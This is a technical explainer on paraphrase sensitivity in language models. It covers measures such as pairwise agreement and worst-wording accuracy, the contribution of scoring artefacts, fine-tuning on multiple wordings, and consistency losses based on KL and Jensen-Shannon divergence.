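# Training language models to answer consistently across paraphrases: consistency losses, contrastive instruction tuning and adversarial training

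## What is paraphrase sensitivity and how is it measured?

Paraphrase sensitivity is a change in a language model's answers, or in its accuracy, when the wording of a request changes but its meaning does not. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) give an example from Llama-2-7B-chat in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. The task was to decide from the subject line "Dermatologists don't like her!" whether an email was spam. When told to judge whether the email should count as spam based on its subject, the model replied that it probably should. When told to examine the email's topic and say whether it belonged in the spam category, the model replied that it did not look like spam, partly because it had no spelling mistakes. An automatic evaluator scored the first answer 0.9922 out of 1 and the second 0.0005.

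The two instructions are two *wordings* of one request. A wording can be a free paraphrase, as here, or it can come from a *template*, a fixed text with slots that turns a dataset example into a prompt, such as "Is this review positive or negative? {review}". *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) treats robustness to templates and robustness to reworded user queries as separate problems. This makes practical sense because a developer who runs one template over thousands of examples can test it beforehand, while an ordinary user phrases a request once and accepts the answer.

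Two wordings are *semantically equivalent* when a correct response to one is a correct response to the other. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a rewording if it leaves the expected answer the same and removes no information needed for that answer. *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury) also requires the output format and every other constraint to stay the same. Someone has to judge whether a paraphrase qualifies, and machine-written ones do not always. In *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), human annotators accepted 83% of single paraphrases from the paper's own generator as faithful. A study that doesn't filter out unfaithful paraphrases counts changed answers to them as sensitivity, even though the answer should change when the task does.

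### Models, training and hidden states

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. For a request $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, a model with weights $\theta$ gives the whole answer the probability

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

To write an answer, the model either picks the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding) or draws tokens at random according to their probabilities (sampling). This choice affects measurements of paraphrase sensitivity because a sampled answer can change even when the prompt's wording stays the same.

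Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on prompts paired with the desired answers. It lowers the cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}(x,y)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

which is small when the model gives the desired answer a high probability. Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks at once, each written as a natural-language instruction. Many experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. Each term of the cross-entropy loss concerns one prompt and its answer. Nothing in the loss compares what the model does with two wordings of the same request.

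Inside the model, every token has a vector at every layer, its *hidden state*, and the final vector at the last position determines the next-token probabilities. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use this to express sensitivity as a difference in log probability. Let $u$ and $v$ be the hidden states for two wordings at some layer, and let $f$ be the log probability of the correct answer's first token as a function of the hidden state. A first-order Taylor expansion followed by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, approximately,

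$$|f(v)-f(u)|\;\le\;\|\nabla f(u)\|\cdot\|v-u\|.$$

If the two vectors were identical, the answers would be too. Liu and Chu measured both factors, the gradient and the distance between the vectors, in Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, using 12 templates. From early to late layers, the gradient shrank, but the distance grew from almost 0 to about 70, and the product rose. In an image classifier that they trained for comparison, pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the network's depth. The result is suggestive but not a full explanation. The product is only an upper bound on the difference between answers, so the difference can be small even when the product is large. Hidden states in these models also usually grow longer with depth, so some of the increase in distance would probably appear anyway.

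### The measures

Mean accuracy is the simplest summary of a model's performance over several wordings, but it does not measure how much the results vary. The table below compares two invented models on four multiple-choice questions, each in five wordings. Both models answer 15 of the 20 prompts correctly.

| Question | Correct answer | Steady model, wordings 1–5 | Agreeing pairs | Variable model, wordings 1–5 | Agreeing pairs |
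| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | A A A A A | 10 of 10 | B A A A B | 4 of 10 |
| 2 | B | B B B B B | 10 of 10 | B C B B B | 6 of 10 |
| 3 | C | C C C C C | 10 of 10 | C C D C C | 6 of 10 |
| 4 | D | A A A A A | 10 of 10 | D D D A D | 6 of 10 |

Each model gets exactly three questions right with any one wording, so the standard deviation of accuracy across wordings is zero for both. The best-to-worst gap is also zero if the tester scores each wording on the whole test. Neither figure distinguishes a model that always fails question 4 from one that fails a different question as the wording changes.

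Pairwise agreement does. For $n$ questions with $k$ wordings each, where $a_{q,i}$ is the answer to question $q$ in wording $i$, it is the share of wording pairs that receive the same answer:

$$A=\frac1n\sum_{q=1}^{n}\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf 1\left[a_{q,i}=a_{q,j}\right].$$

The steady model scores 1 and the variable model scores 22/40, or 0.55. The formula ignores whether answers are correct, so the steady model scores 1 even though it gives the same wrong answer to question 4 all five times. A model that answered A to everything would also score 1. Agreement is therefore informative only alongside accuracy. Measuring agreement between long free-text answers also requires a rule for when two answers count as the same.

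A stricter score counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every wording. The steady model scores 75% and the variable model 0%. This is the same as scoring each question on its worst wording. Scoring each question on its best wording gives 75% and 100%, so the gap between best and worst is now 0 points for the steady model and 100 for the variable one. Papers use "worst prompt" whether the wording is picked for each question or once for the whole test, but picking for each question always gives a gap at least as large. Real models show the same pattern in milder form. Yu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, simple factual questions in up to eight paraphrases each. It correctly answered 24.5% of the individual prompts, 10.8% of the questions in every paraphrase, and 40.8% in at least one.

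Scores based on the worst case get worse as more wordings are tested. For Llama-2-70B-chat, Cao and colleagues found an average best-to-worst gap of 16.3 points with two wordings, 33.6 with five and 45.5 with eleven. Gaps from studies that used different numbers of wordings are therefore not comparable.

Random variation inflates all of these measures. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) correct for it by sending the identical prompt twice and subtracting the model's agreement with itself from its agreement across wordings. A negative result is the drop in agreement caused by rewording alone. The correction fails for a very erratic model, whose agreement on identical prompts is already so low that rewording can hardly reduce it. They therefore do not interpret cases where the repeats agree less than 90% of the time.

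Romanou and colleagues instead split the variance of correctness. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $D$ the question and $P$ the wording. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb E_P[Y\mid D]\big)+\mathbb E_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big],$$

where the left-hand term of the sum reflects how hard the questions are for the model and the right-hand term reflects wording. In the table, wording accounts for none of the steady model's variance and 96% of the variable model's.

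### How large the effect is

Cao and colleagues built an early benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, that tests whole user queries rather than templates. It has 100 queries on varied subjects, each with ten paraphrases that GPT-4 wrote and people then checked and revised. The score is a win rate, the estimated probability that GPT-4 Turbo, as evaluator, prefers the tested model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's own. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.18% over all wordings. It reached 54.86% with the best wording of each query, about level with GPT-4 Turbo, and 9.38% with the worst, a gap of 45.48 points. The worst wording for one model was seldom the worst for another. Larger Llama-2 models scored higher on average but were not more stable. From 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters, the average rose from 19.5 to 24.0 to 29.2, while the standard deviation across wordings went from 13.3 to 16.3 to 15.6.

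Those models date from 2023. Yu and colleagues tested newer ones on SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions. They took the questions each model had answered correctly and reworded them. The table gives the share of these questions that the model then got wrong.

| Model | One paraphrase | At least one of five paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.4% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.3% | 56.9% |
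| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.1% | 37.5% |
| GPT-5 | 9.8% | 25.3% |

A failure counted only if a separate model judged the paraphrase equivalent to the original, and the tested models answered without sampling. The figures still belong near the upper end of what a user would see, because the paraphrases came from a small model that Yu and colleagues had trained with rewards for provoking wrong answers. Its instruction suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic phrasing. The measure also counts only answers that changed from right to wrong under a paraphrase, so it leaves out those that changed from wrong to right.

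Ordinary paraphrases of multiple-choice questions have a much smaller effect. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o reword six benchmarks in three ways and recorded the largest drop in accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.38 points on average, and GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, lost 5.66. Six open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters lost between 0 and 1.2 points. Typing errors and stray spaces lowered accuracy more, by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5.

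These results conflict with Yu's less than they seem to, because accuracy over a whole benchmark barely changes if a paraphrase spoils some answers and corrects about as many, as happens with the variable model in the invented example. When Romanou and colleagues looked at single questions, changes to the prompt accounted for roughly half the variance in correctness for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares include the effects of typing errors and added characters as well as paraphrases. They also include any random variation, because they come from single runs, and the researchers treat them as upper bounds. In 63% of cases, a single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open models.

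*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest recent collection of reworded prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote ten variants of each of 12,000 instructions, Qwen-plus produced 132,000 responses, and another model graded them from 1 to 100. The paper reports a "scaling law" in which instructions with a higher mean score have a smaller standard deviation ($R^2=0.70$). This law relates two properties of an instruction for a single model, so it reveals little about the effect of model size. Part of the relationship is arithmetic, because scores stop at 100 and a mean near the top leaves little room for spread, while a single failed variant both lowers the mean and widens the spread. The variants also include typing errors, irrelevant background and deliberate vagueness, so the collection measures more than paraphrase sensitivity.

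*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) directly compares models of different sizes. Choi put multiple-choice questions in three wordings and took the standard deviation of accuracy across the wordings of each question. Converted back from his logarithmic scale, the average on general-knowledge questions was about 0.22 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.11 for the 70B model and 0.10 for the 405B model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most consistent model he tested, averaged 0.09. The improvement from 8B to 70B is probably smaller than it appears, because Choi kept only questions on which Llama-3.1-8B had been inconsistent. This bias does not affect the comparison between the 70B and 405B models, which shows very little improvement. On mathematics questions, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was more consistent than the 30-billion-parameter one.

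Rewording affects the answers of newer and larger models less, clearly so in Yu's comparison, but the trend is uneven and the remaining effect is not negligible. Longer reasoning does not always protect a model from noise in the input either. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated typing errors lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode by 0.147 on average, the largest fall among the frontier configurations in that study. Typing errors are not paraphrases, though, and none of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

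### How much of it comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are graded. Many benchmarks use log-likelihood scoring, which takes the answer option the model rates most probable as its choice, without letting it write a reply. Others search the model's reply for a string in a fixed format. Either method can mark a model wrong even when it can give the correct answer in its own words.

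They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates, and graded the replies with a language model that saw the question and the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.005 when the language model graded the replies. The average rank correlation between templates, over the four open models, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the conventional grader is a program that checks whether two expressions are algebraically equal, both methods found little sensitivity.

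This is strong evidence against the largest figures in the older literature. For the multiple-choice sets, however, the comparison changes both how the tester obtains the answer (option probabilities or a written reply) and how they grade it, so not all of the reduction is due to better grading.

It is weaker evidence that models are stable question by question. Hua and colleagues also had people grade replies, generated with greedy decoding, to 50 questions from each benchmark. The verdict, right or wrong, was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions overall and for 52% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. They read this as high agreement, but the verdict changed with the template for more than a quarter of the questions overall and nearly half on GPQA. A standard deviation of 0.005 is compatible with these changes, as the variable model illustrates.

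Maiti and Chowdhury asked eight open models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and reply in a strict JSON format, using a base prompt and three paraphrases of it. Qwen2.5-7B met all the format requirements in 50.3% of replies to the base prompt, 58.0% with one paraphrase and 0.7% with another. Yet the category it chose mostly stayed the same, with agreement often above 90%. Paraphrasing would therefore appear to cause a large drop in performance if replies were graded on format, but almost none if format errors were ignored. Those errors would still matter to a program that has to parse the replies.

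The main reply to the artefact argument is that language models used as graders are themselves sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 such judges on 880 items, giving each judge two equivalent instructions per item, twice each. One such pair was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Beyond the disagreement found when the same instruction was repeated, rewording lowered agreement by 0.181 for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, 0.057 for judging factual correctness, 0.045 for choosing the better of two responses and 0.034 for choosing the more relevant passage. When the analysis allowed for the similarity of models from the same company, only the effects on coherence and factual correctness were clearly above 0.02, the threshold for practical importance. Within a model family, parameter count did not predict stability. *The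 Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a much smaller test, compared two equivalent judging prompts on ten questions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both prompts for eight questions and GPT-4.1-mini for seven.

This objection is weaker against Hua's result than against scores with no reference answer. Hua and colleagues kept the judging instruction fixed while they varied the templates, and they checked the grader against human judgments. Their grader also compared replies with known answers, which is closer to the factual task than to rating coherence. Without a reference answer, a different judging instruction could noticeably shift scores such as the win rates in RobustAlpacaEval and the 1-to-100 marks of Xie and colleagues. Log-likelihood scoring and rigid matching explain some of the most dramatic numbers, but individual answers still change with the wording when the grading is sound.

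### Remedies in training and at run time

Some remedies act when a request arrives and leave the model unchanged. Prompt search looks for a wording that works well, but it usually needs labelled test examples, which a user with one question does not have. Calibration adjusts the output probabilities to offset the bias that a particular prompt introduces. Rewriting uses a model to rephrase the request first. Xie and colleagues built an agent that adds technical terms and explicit directions, and it cut the variance of code-generation scores by 40.7%. But when Cao and colleagues had Llama-2-70B-chat improve its own prompts, its average win rate fell from 29.2% to 15.7%. They also tested a form of voting that averages the next-token probabilities over all the wordings of a request, so that every wording gets the same answer. Voting raised the model's worst-wording score from 9.4% to 31.4% but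 lowered its best-wording score from 54.9% to 31.4%, and it multiplies the computation for every request by the number of wordings. Training-time remedies instead change the weights, through further training on several wordings, an added loss or deliberate perturbations. The extra work happens once, before deployment, and later requests need no extra wordings or passes through the model, which is the advantage Fu and Barez cite for working on training. However, these remedies require access to the weights and can alter behaviour unrelated to wording.

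## How far does training on many wordings get without a new loss?

The simplest training-time remedy keeps the cross-entropy loss and changes only the data. Each question appears in several wordings, all paired with the same answer. For $n$ questions with $K$ wordings each, where $x_q^{(k)}$ is question $q$ in wording $k$ and $y_q$ is its answer, training lowers

$$\mathcal L_{\text{multi}}(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{q=1}^{n}\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}\big(x_q^{(k)},\,y_q\big).$$

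A developer can also draw one wording at random for each example, which lowers the same quantity on average and takes no more compute than ordinary fine-tuning.

Like ordinary cross-entropy, this loss has no term that compares two wordings. Suppose a yes-or-no question has two wordings, and a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 in one and 0.4 in the other. Its average loss is 0.51, the same as that of a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 in both. Under greedy decoding, however, the first model gives a different answer to each wording, while the second answers both correctly.

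Training on many wordings produces agreement indirectly, by giving every wording the same target answer. The loss reaches zero only when the model is certain of the correct answer in every wording, so all its answers then match. The training signal is also strongest for the failing wording. If $p$ is the probability of the correct answer, the gradient with respect to that answer's score, before conversion to a probability, has size $1-p$. For the uneven model, that is 0.6 in the bad wording and 0.1 in the good one.

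If the model cannot learn the answer to a question, nothing in the loss keeps its wrong answers the same across wordings. The loss also doesn't constrain wordings outside the training set, so any benefit there has to come from generalisation. Finally, the wordings must share a target, and they don't if one template asks for "yes" or "no" and another for "true" or "false". In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) therefore groups templates by the response they expect before applying any method that compares them.

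### Where the wordings come from

The earliest work of this kind used templates written by people. Sadrieh took between 4 and 15 per dataset from a public collection called PromptSource, and had to filter them by hand. Some did not fit the current version of their dataset. Others turned the example into a different task, or had a correct answer that nobody could guess. For one template, which read "What is this question asking for? Where is the Eiffel Tower?", the only answer counted as correct was "other location".

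Writing templates by hand is slow, so most recent studies generate paraphrases with a language model and use a second model to check whether the meaning is unchanged. It is hard to get paraphrases that are both faithful and different. Near-copies teach the model little, and paraphrases that change the meaning do more damage because they pair a changed question with the old answer. Yu and colleagues compared several generators on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their judge accepted 98.7% of Qwen3-8B's paraphrases, but many were near-copies, and the mean diversity score was 0.48. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.90 for diversity, but only 64.7% of its paraphrases passed. DeepSeek-V3 did well on both measures (96.4% and 0.88), although it was also the judge.

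Automatic checks miss some of this drift. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) paraphrased written instructions for simulated robots and kept only paraphrases that passed a judge model and a similarity threshold. One of the researchers later judged that 78 of the 240 paraphrases used for evaluation (32%) changed the task. A pass from a judge model is therefore weak evidence of equivalence, although only one person made these judgments. Restricting the analysis to the paraphrases that the researcher accepted barely changed the results.

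### Changing the prompt during training

In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) named the method prompt-agnostic fine-tuning. Ten language models wrote prompts for each task, some based on human examples and some not. The researchers kept 400 prompts for training and 50 for testing. The training schedule is simple: use a randomly chosen prompt for $K$ consecutive steps, then draw another. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with LoRA on four datasets of common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension, one of them split into two difficulty levels. The comparison models were trained with the same number of examples and epochs but with only one prompt, chosen in one of four ways. The table shows averages over the five test sets, with the standard deviation across the 50 test prompts.

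| Prompt used in fine-tuning | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 61.2% | 8.4 |
| One, designed by a person | 81.9% | 4.8 |
| One, most accurate on the training set | 80.3% | 3.6 |
| One, from a search for robust prompts (BATprompt) | 81.6% | 3.5 |
| One, from a search for accurate prompts (ZOPO) | 83.3% | 3.6 |
| 400, changed every 4 steps (PAFT) | 87.5% | 1.3 |

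The PAFT row uses $K=4$ for every dataset, while the paper's headline row uses the best $K$ for each. The choice makes little difference, since average accuracy stayed between 86.9% and 87.5% for every $K$ from 1 to 8. About ten prompts were often enough for most of the benefit. Training took 3.1 hours on average, the same as with one prompt, because PAFT replaces the prompt and adds no examples.

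The models trained with PAFT also finished the tests about four times as fast as those trained on one prompt, which Wei and colleagues attribute to shorter answers. If they are right, some of the single-prompt models' errors may have come from rambling replies to unfamiliar prompts rather than from poor reasoning. The study does not separate these two causes.

The test prompts are also less new than the design suggests. They come from the same ten models as the training prompts, and one of the sample prompts printed in the paper, for HellaSwag (a test of choosing how a passage continues), appears word for word in both sets. One duplicate would not explain the difference in the table, but the 1.3 was measured on prompts much like those in training, and ordinary users may write quite different ones.

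Li and colleagues provide a cleaner test of whether the wordings themselves matter. They used OpenVLA, a robot controller made by adapting a 7-billion-parameter language model to output movements. Its developers had fine-tuned it on ten tasks, with one wording of the instruction for each. It succeeded in 85.6% of episodes with the original wordings and 47.6% with paraphrases. Li and colleagues trained it for 2,000 more steps on the same demonstrations with 210 paraphrased instructions, and trained a control for just as long on the original wordings.

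With paraphrased instructions, success rose to 83.6% for the model trained on paraphrases but only to 50.8% for the control, so the extra training steps explain very little of the improvement. On more polite and roundabout phrasings withheld from training, the scores were 83.6% and 56.4%. On the original strings, the two models lost 4.0 and 2.8 points, which is within the range of chance. The model trained on paraphrases still depended on its instructions, since it succeeded in only 2.8% of episodes when told to do a different task. However, a model that has seen only ten instruction strings is an extreme case, and a general-purpose chat model has much less to gain.

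### Steadier answers or better ones?

To test whether such training also makes answers to individual questions more consistent, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with plain cross-entropy on paraphrased questions from SimpleQuestions. They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same test, on questions outside the training data. Fine-tuning raised the share of questions answered correctly in every paraphrase from 10.8% to 19.1%, but lowered the share answered correctly in at least one from 40.8% to 35.9%.

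The model went from being fully reliable on about a quarter of the questions it could sometimes answer to about half. It did not learn many new facts, and it lost some correct answers it had been getting by luck. The same pattern appeared more weakly on PopQA, another set of factual questions, which was not used in training. No control was trained on the original wordings, so some of the gain may come from practice with this kind of question.

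Sadrieh's results are less encouraging than Yu's. In four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, training on many templates raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation between wordings of the same question. The most likely reason for the difference is the choice of test. Sadrieh trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others whose tasks were not in the training data, while Yu tested on further factual questions. Consistency learned on one task may not carry over to another.

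### Teaching a model to check its own paraphrase

In RoParQ, the benchmark of reworded multiple-choice questions, Minjoon Choi trained the model to write out a comparison between wordings. He had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrase 31,610 questions. A judge model, Llama-3.1-8B, then answered the original and both paraphrases eight times each, with the options in a different order each time. Choi counted a wording as passed if all eight answers were correct, and kept the questions where one or two of the three wordings passed, which were about a third of the total.

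His measure, XParaCon (cross-paraphrase consistency), puts the spread between wordings on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{XParaCon}=-\log_2\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\right),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the three wordings of question $i$. A rise of one point means that the average spread has halved.

Fine-tuning used LoRA and ordinary cross-entropy. The model was instructed to restate the question, write a paraphrase, check that the same option was still correct, and then answer with a brief justification. The last column of the table gives the score of a larger model from the same family without this training.

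| Model and subject | Accuracy, before → after | XParaCon, before → after | Larger model's XParaCon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 2.19 → 2.63 | 3.22 (70B) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 1.92 → 2.32 | 3.11 (70B) |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 2.66 → 2.85 | 3.12 (24B) |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 2.73 → 2.62 | 3.44 (24B) |
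| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 2.85 → 2.92 | 3.14 (30B) |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.49 → 4.86 | 4.03 (30B) |

Consistency improved in five of the six rows. On general knowledge, the fine-tuned models closed between a quarter and a little under half of the gap to larger models in the same families. In mathematics, Qwen3-4B beats the 30B model, but it already did before fine-tuning. Choi therefore overstates the result in concluding that small models can match much larger ones after this training. Llama became more consistent in mathematics but got more questions wrong.

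Even the improvements are hard to attribute to training alone. The fine-tuned models were told to paraphrase and check at test time as well as in training, while the original models got a plain instruction. Nobody ran the original models with the longer instruction, which might have helped them too. The questions were also chosen because Llama answered them inconsistently, so almost any change to Llama would make it look steadier on them. Mistral and Qwen, which were not used to choose the questions, did gain much less on general knowledge. Finally, writing out a paraphrase before each answer takes extra computation on every request, so the method is only partly a training-time remedy.

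### What one instruction can do

The PAFT table suggests that fine-tuning on one instruction can also reduce paraphrase sensitivity, since all four single-prompt models varied less than the model without fine-tuning. Jaekeol Choi (2026) studied this effect directly in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* The task was to label a passage as relevant or irrelevant to a search query. Each run used the same 10,000 query–passage pairs and a single instruction. The short instruction asked whether the passage answers the query. The detailed one added a strict definition of relevance and told the model to reject passages that only touch on the topic.

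He then tested every model with ten other instructions, which GPT-5.5 had drafted and he had screened by hand. He scored the models by nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model places the most relevant passages in its top ten. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of that score across the ten instructions, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction |
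| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |

The two smaller Qwen models became 54% to 71% less sensitive whichever instruction they had trained on, and the confidence intervals exclude zero. Most of the drop in sensitivity came from better results with the bad instructions. With the short training instruction, the 1.7B model's lowest score rose from 0.20 to 0.48, and its highest from 0.48 to 0.55.

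The 8B model had little sensitivity to wording left to remove. Its sensitivity fell after training on the short instruction and rose after training on the detailed one, but neither change is distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two changes is distinguishable from zero (0.0103, with a 95% interval from 0.0021 to 0.0173), and it had the same sign in all three runs. A third instruction, which also spelled out what to reject, gave almost the same difference from the short one. After training on the detailed instruction, the 8B model improved on eight of the ten test instructions and got worse on two, so its average score rose even though its scores varied more across instructions. Gemma leaned the same way without a clear difference, and Mistral showed no such pattern, so size alone does not predict the outcome.

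The training instructions differ in length, detail and strictness all at once, so the results don't show which property matters. Similarity to the test instructions may be what matters. The short training instruction contains the phrase "answers the query", and at least two of the ten test instructions use that phrase or a close variant.

The scoring method matters at this scale as well. Qwen3-8B was also fine-tuned to judge whether products matched a shopper's search. When the model wrote out its label, its sensitivity rose after fine-tuning from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171, depending on the training instruction. When the score instead came from comparing the probabilities of the two labels, sensitivity started at 0.0136, then fell to 0.0119 with one training instruction and rose slightly to 0.0138 with the other. More than 99% of the written labels were valid, so formatting errors cannot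 explain the difference between the scoring methods.

Training on one instruction helped here, while more training on fixed strings did little for Li's robot, possibly because every example in the search task carries the same instruction. That instruction doesn't help the model determine which label is correct, so the model can learn the task from the examples and rely less on the instruction's text. The robot's instruction determines which of ten tasks it should perform. If this explanation is right, training on one wording should help least where the request determines what to do, as it does in most conversations with a chatbot, though neither study tested this.

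### The baseline for added losses

Plain fine-tuning on one instruction can make a model less sensitive to wording than the untuned model, so such a drop is poor evidence for any special method. Beating single-wording training is not enough either, because a loss that compares wordings needs several of them in its training data, and training on several wordings helps by itself. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, found that training on several templates beat training on one for the same number of steps. It also cut the divergence between a model's outputs for different templates two- to fivefold on held-out examples of the training tasks, although no term in the loss targeted that divergence. An added loss is worth its complexity only if it beats cross-entropy on the same wordings. There is room for it to do so, because a best-to-worst gap of 40–57% of performance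 remained in their experiments.

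## How does a consistency loss work?

A consistency loss adds the comparison between wordings that cross-entropy lacks. For $K$ wordings of one request with the answer $y$, a typical training objective is

$$\mathcal L=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}\big(x^{(k)},y\big)+\lambda\,\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}D(p_i,p_j),$$

where $p_i$ is the model's probability distribution over answers when it reads wording $i$, $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of agreement relative to correctness. The added term separates the two models from the earlier yes-or-no example, which have the same average cross-entropy. If $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the term is 0.148 for the model with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 and 0 for the one with 0.6 in both wordings.

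The sum over pairs has the same structure as pairwise agreement, which counts how often two wordings get the same answer. The loss uses the distance between two answer distributions because that distance changes smoothly with the weights. Agreement can't serve as a loss because a small change to the weights usually leaves the most probable answers unchanged, so there is no gradient to follow.

### KL divergence and Jensen–Shannon divergence

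The usual starting point for $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and its unit with the natural logarithm is the nat. Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" the probabilities $p=(0.7,\,0.3)$ in one wording and $q=(0.4,\,0.6)$ in another. Then

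$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.4}+0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.6}\approx0.184,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.7}+0.6\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.3}\approx0.192.$$

The two values differ because each direction weights the log ratios by a different distribution. The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the asymmetry by comparing both distributions with their average $m=\tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

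Here $m=(0.55,\,0.45)$, the two KL terms are 0.047 and 0.045, and their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0.046. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds $\ln 2\approx0.693$, whereas $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to an answer that has nonzero probability under $p$. For distributions as close as these, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about a quarter of the KL divergence between $p$ and $q$ in either direction, so a weight $\lambda$ that suits one divergence doesn't suit the other.

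What matters for training is the gradient. To compare the options, hold the first wording fixed at $p$ and train only the second, $q$. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a study of training one model to imitate another, derives the gradients with respect to the score of answer $v$ before its conversion to a probability:

$$\text{for }\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q):\;\; q_v-p_v,\qquad\qquad \text{for }\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p):\;\; q_v\left[\ln\frac{q_v}{p_v}-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right].$$

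The same calculation for the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives $\tfrac12 q_v\left[\ln(q_v/m_v)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)\right]$. The table applies these formulas to the mild disagreement above and to a confident one, where "yes" has probability 0.99 under the first wording and 0.01 under the second. "Pull" is the size of the gradient on the score of "yes". The last row shows cross-entropy on the second wording when "yes" is correct.

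| Loss | Mild: value | Mild: pull | Confident: value | Confident: pull |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL(p‖q), "forward" | 0.184 | 0.300 | 4.503 | 0.980 |
| KL(q‖p), "reverse" | 0.192 | 0.301 | 4.503 | 0.091 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.046 | 0.073 | 0.637 | 0.023 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.916 | 0.600 | 4.605 | 0.990 |

For the mild disagreement, the direction of KL makes almost no difference because, as *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) shows, both directions have the same leading-order gradient near agreement. For the confident disagreement, the gradient of forward KL is more than ten times as large as that of reverse KL. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has a smaller gradient for the confident disagreement than for the mild one, even though its value is near the maximum. A Jensen–Shannon loss is therefore unlikely to destabilise training, but it is slow to correct a model that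 is confidently wrong in one wording.

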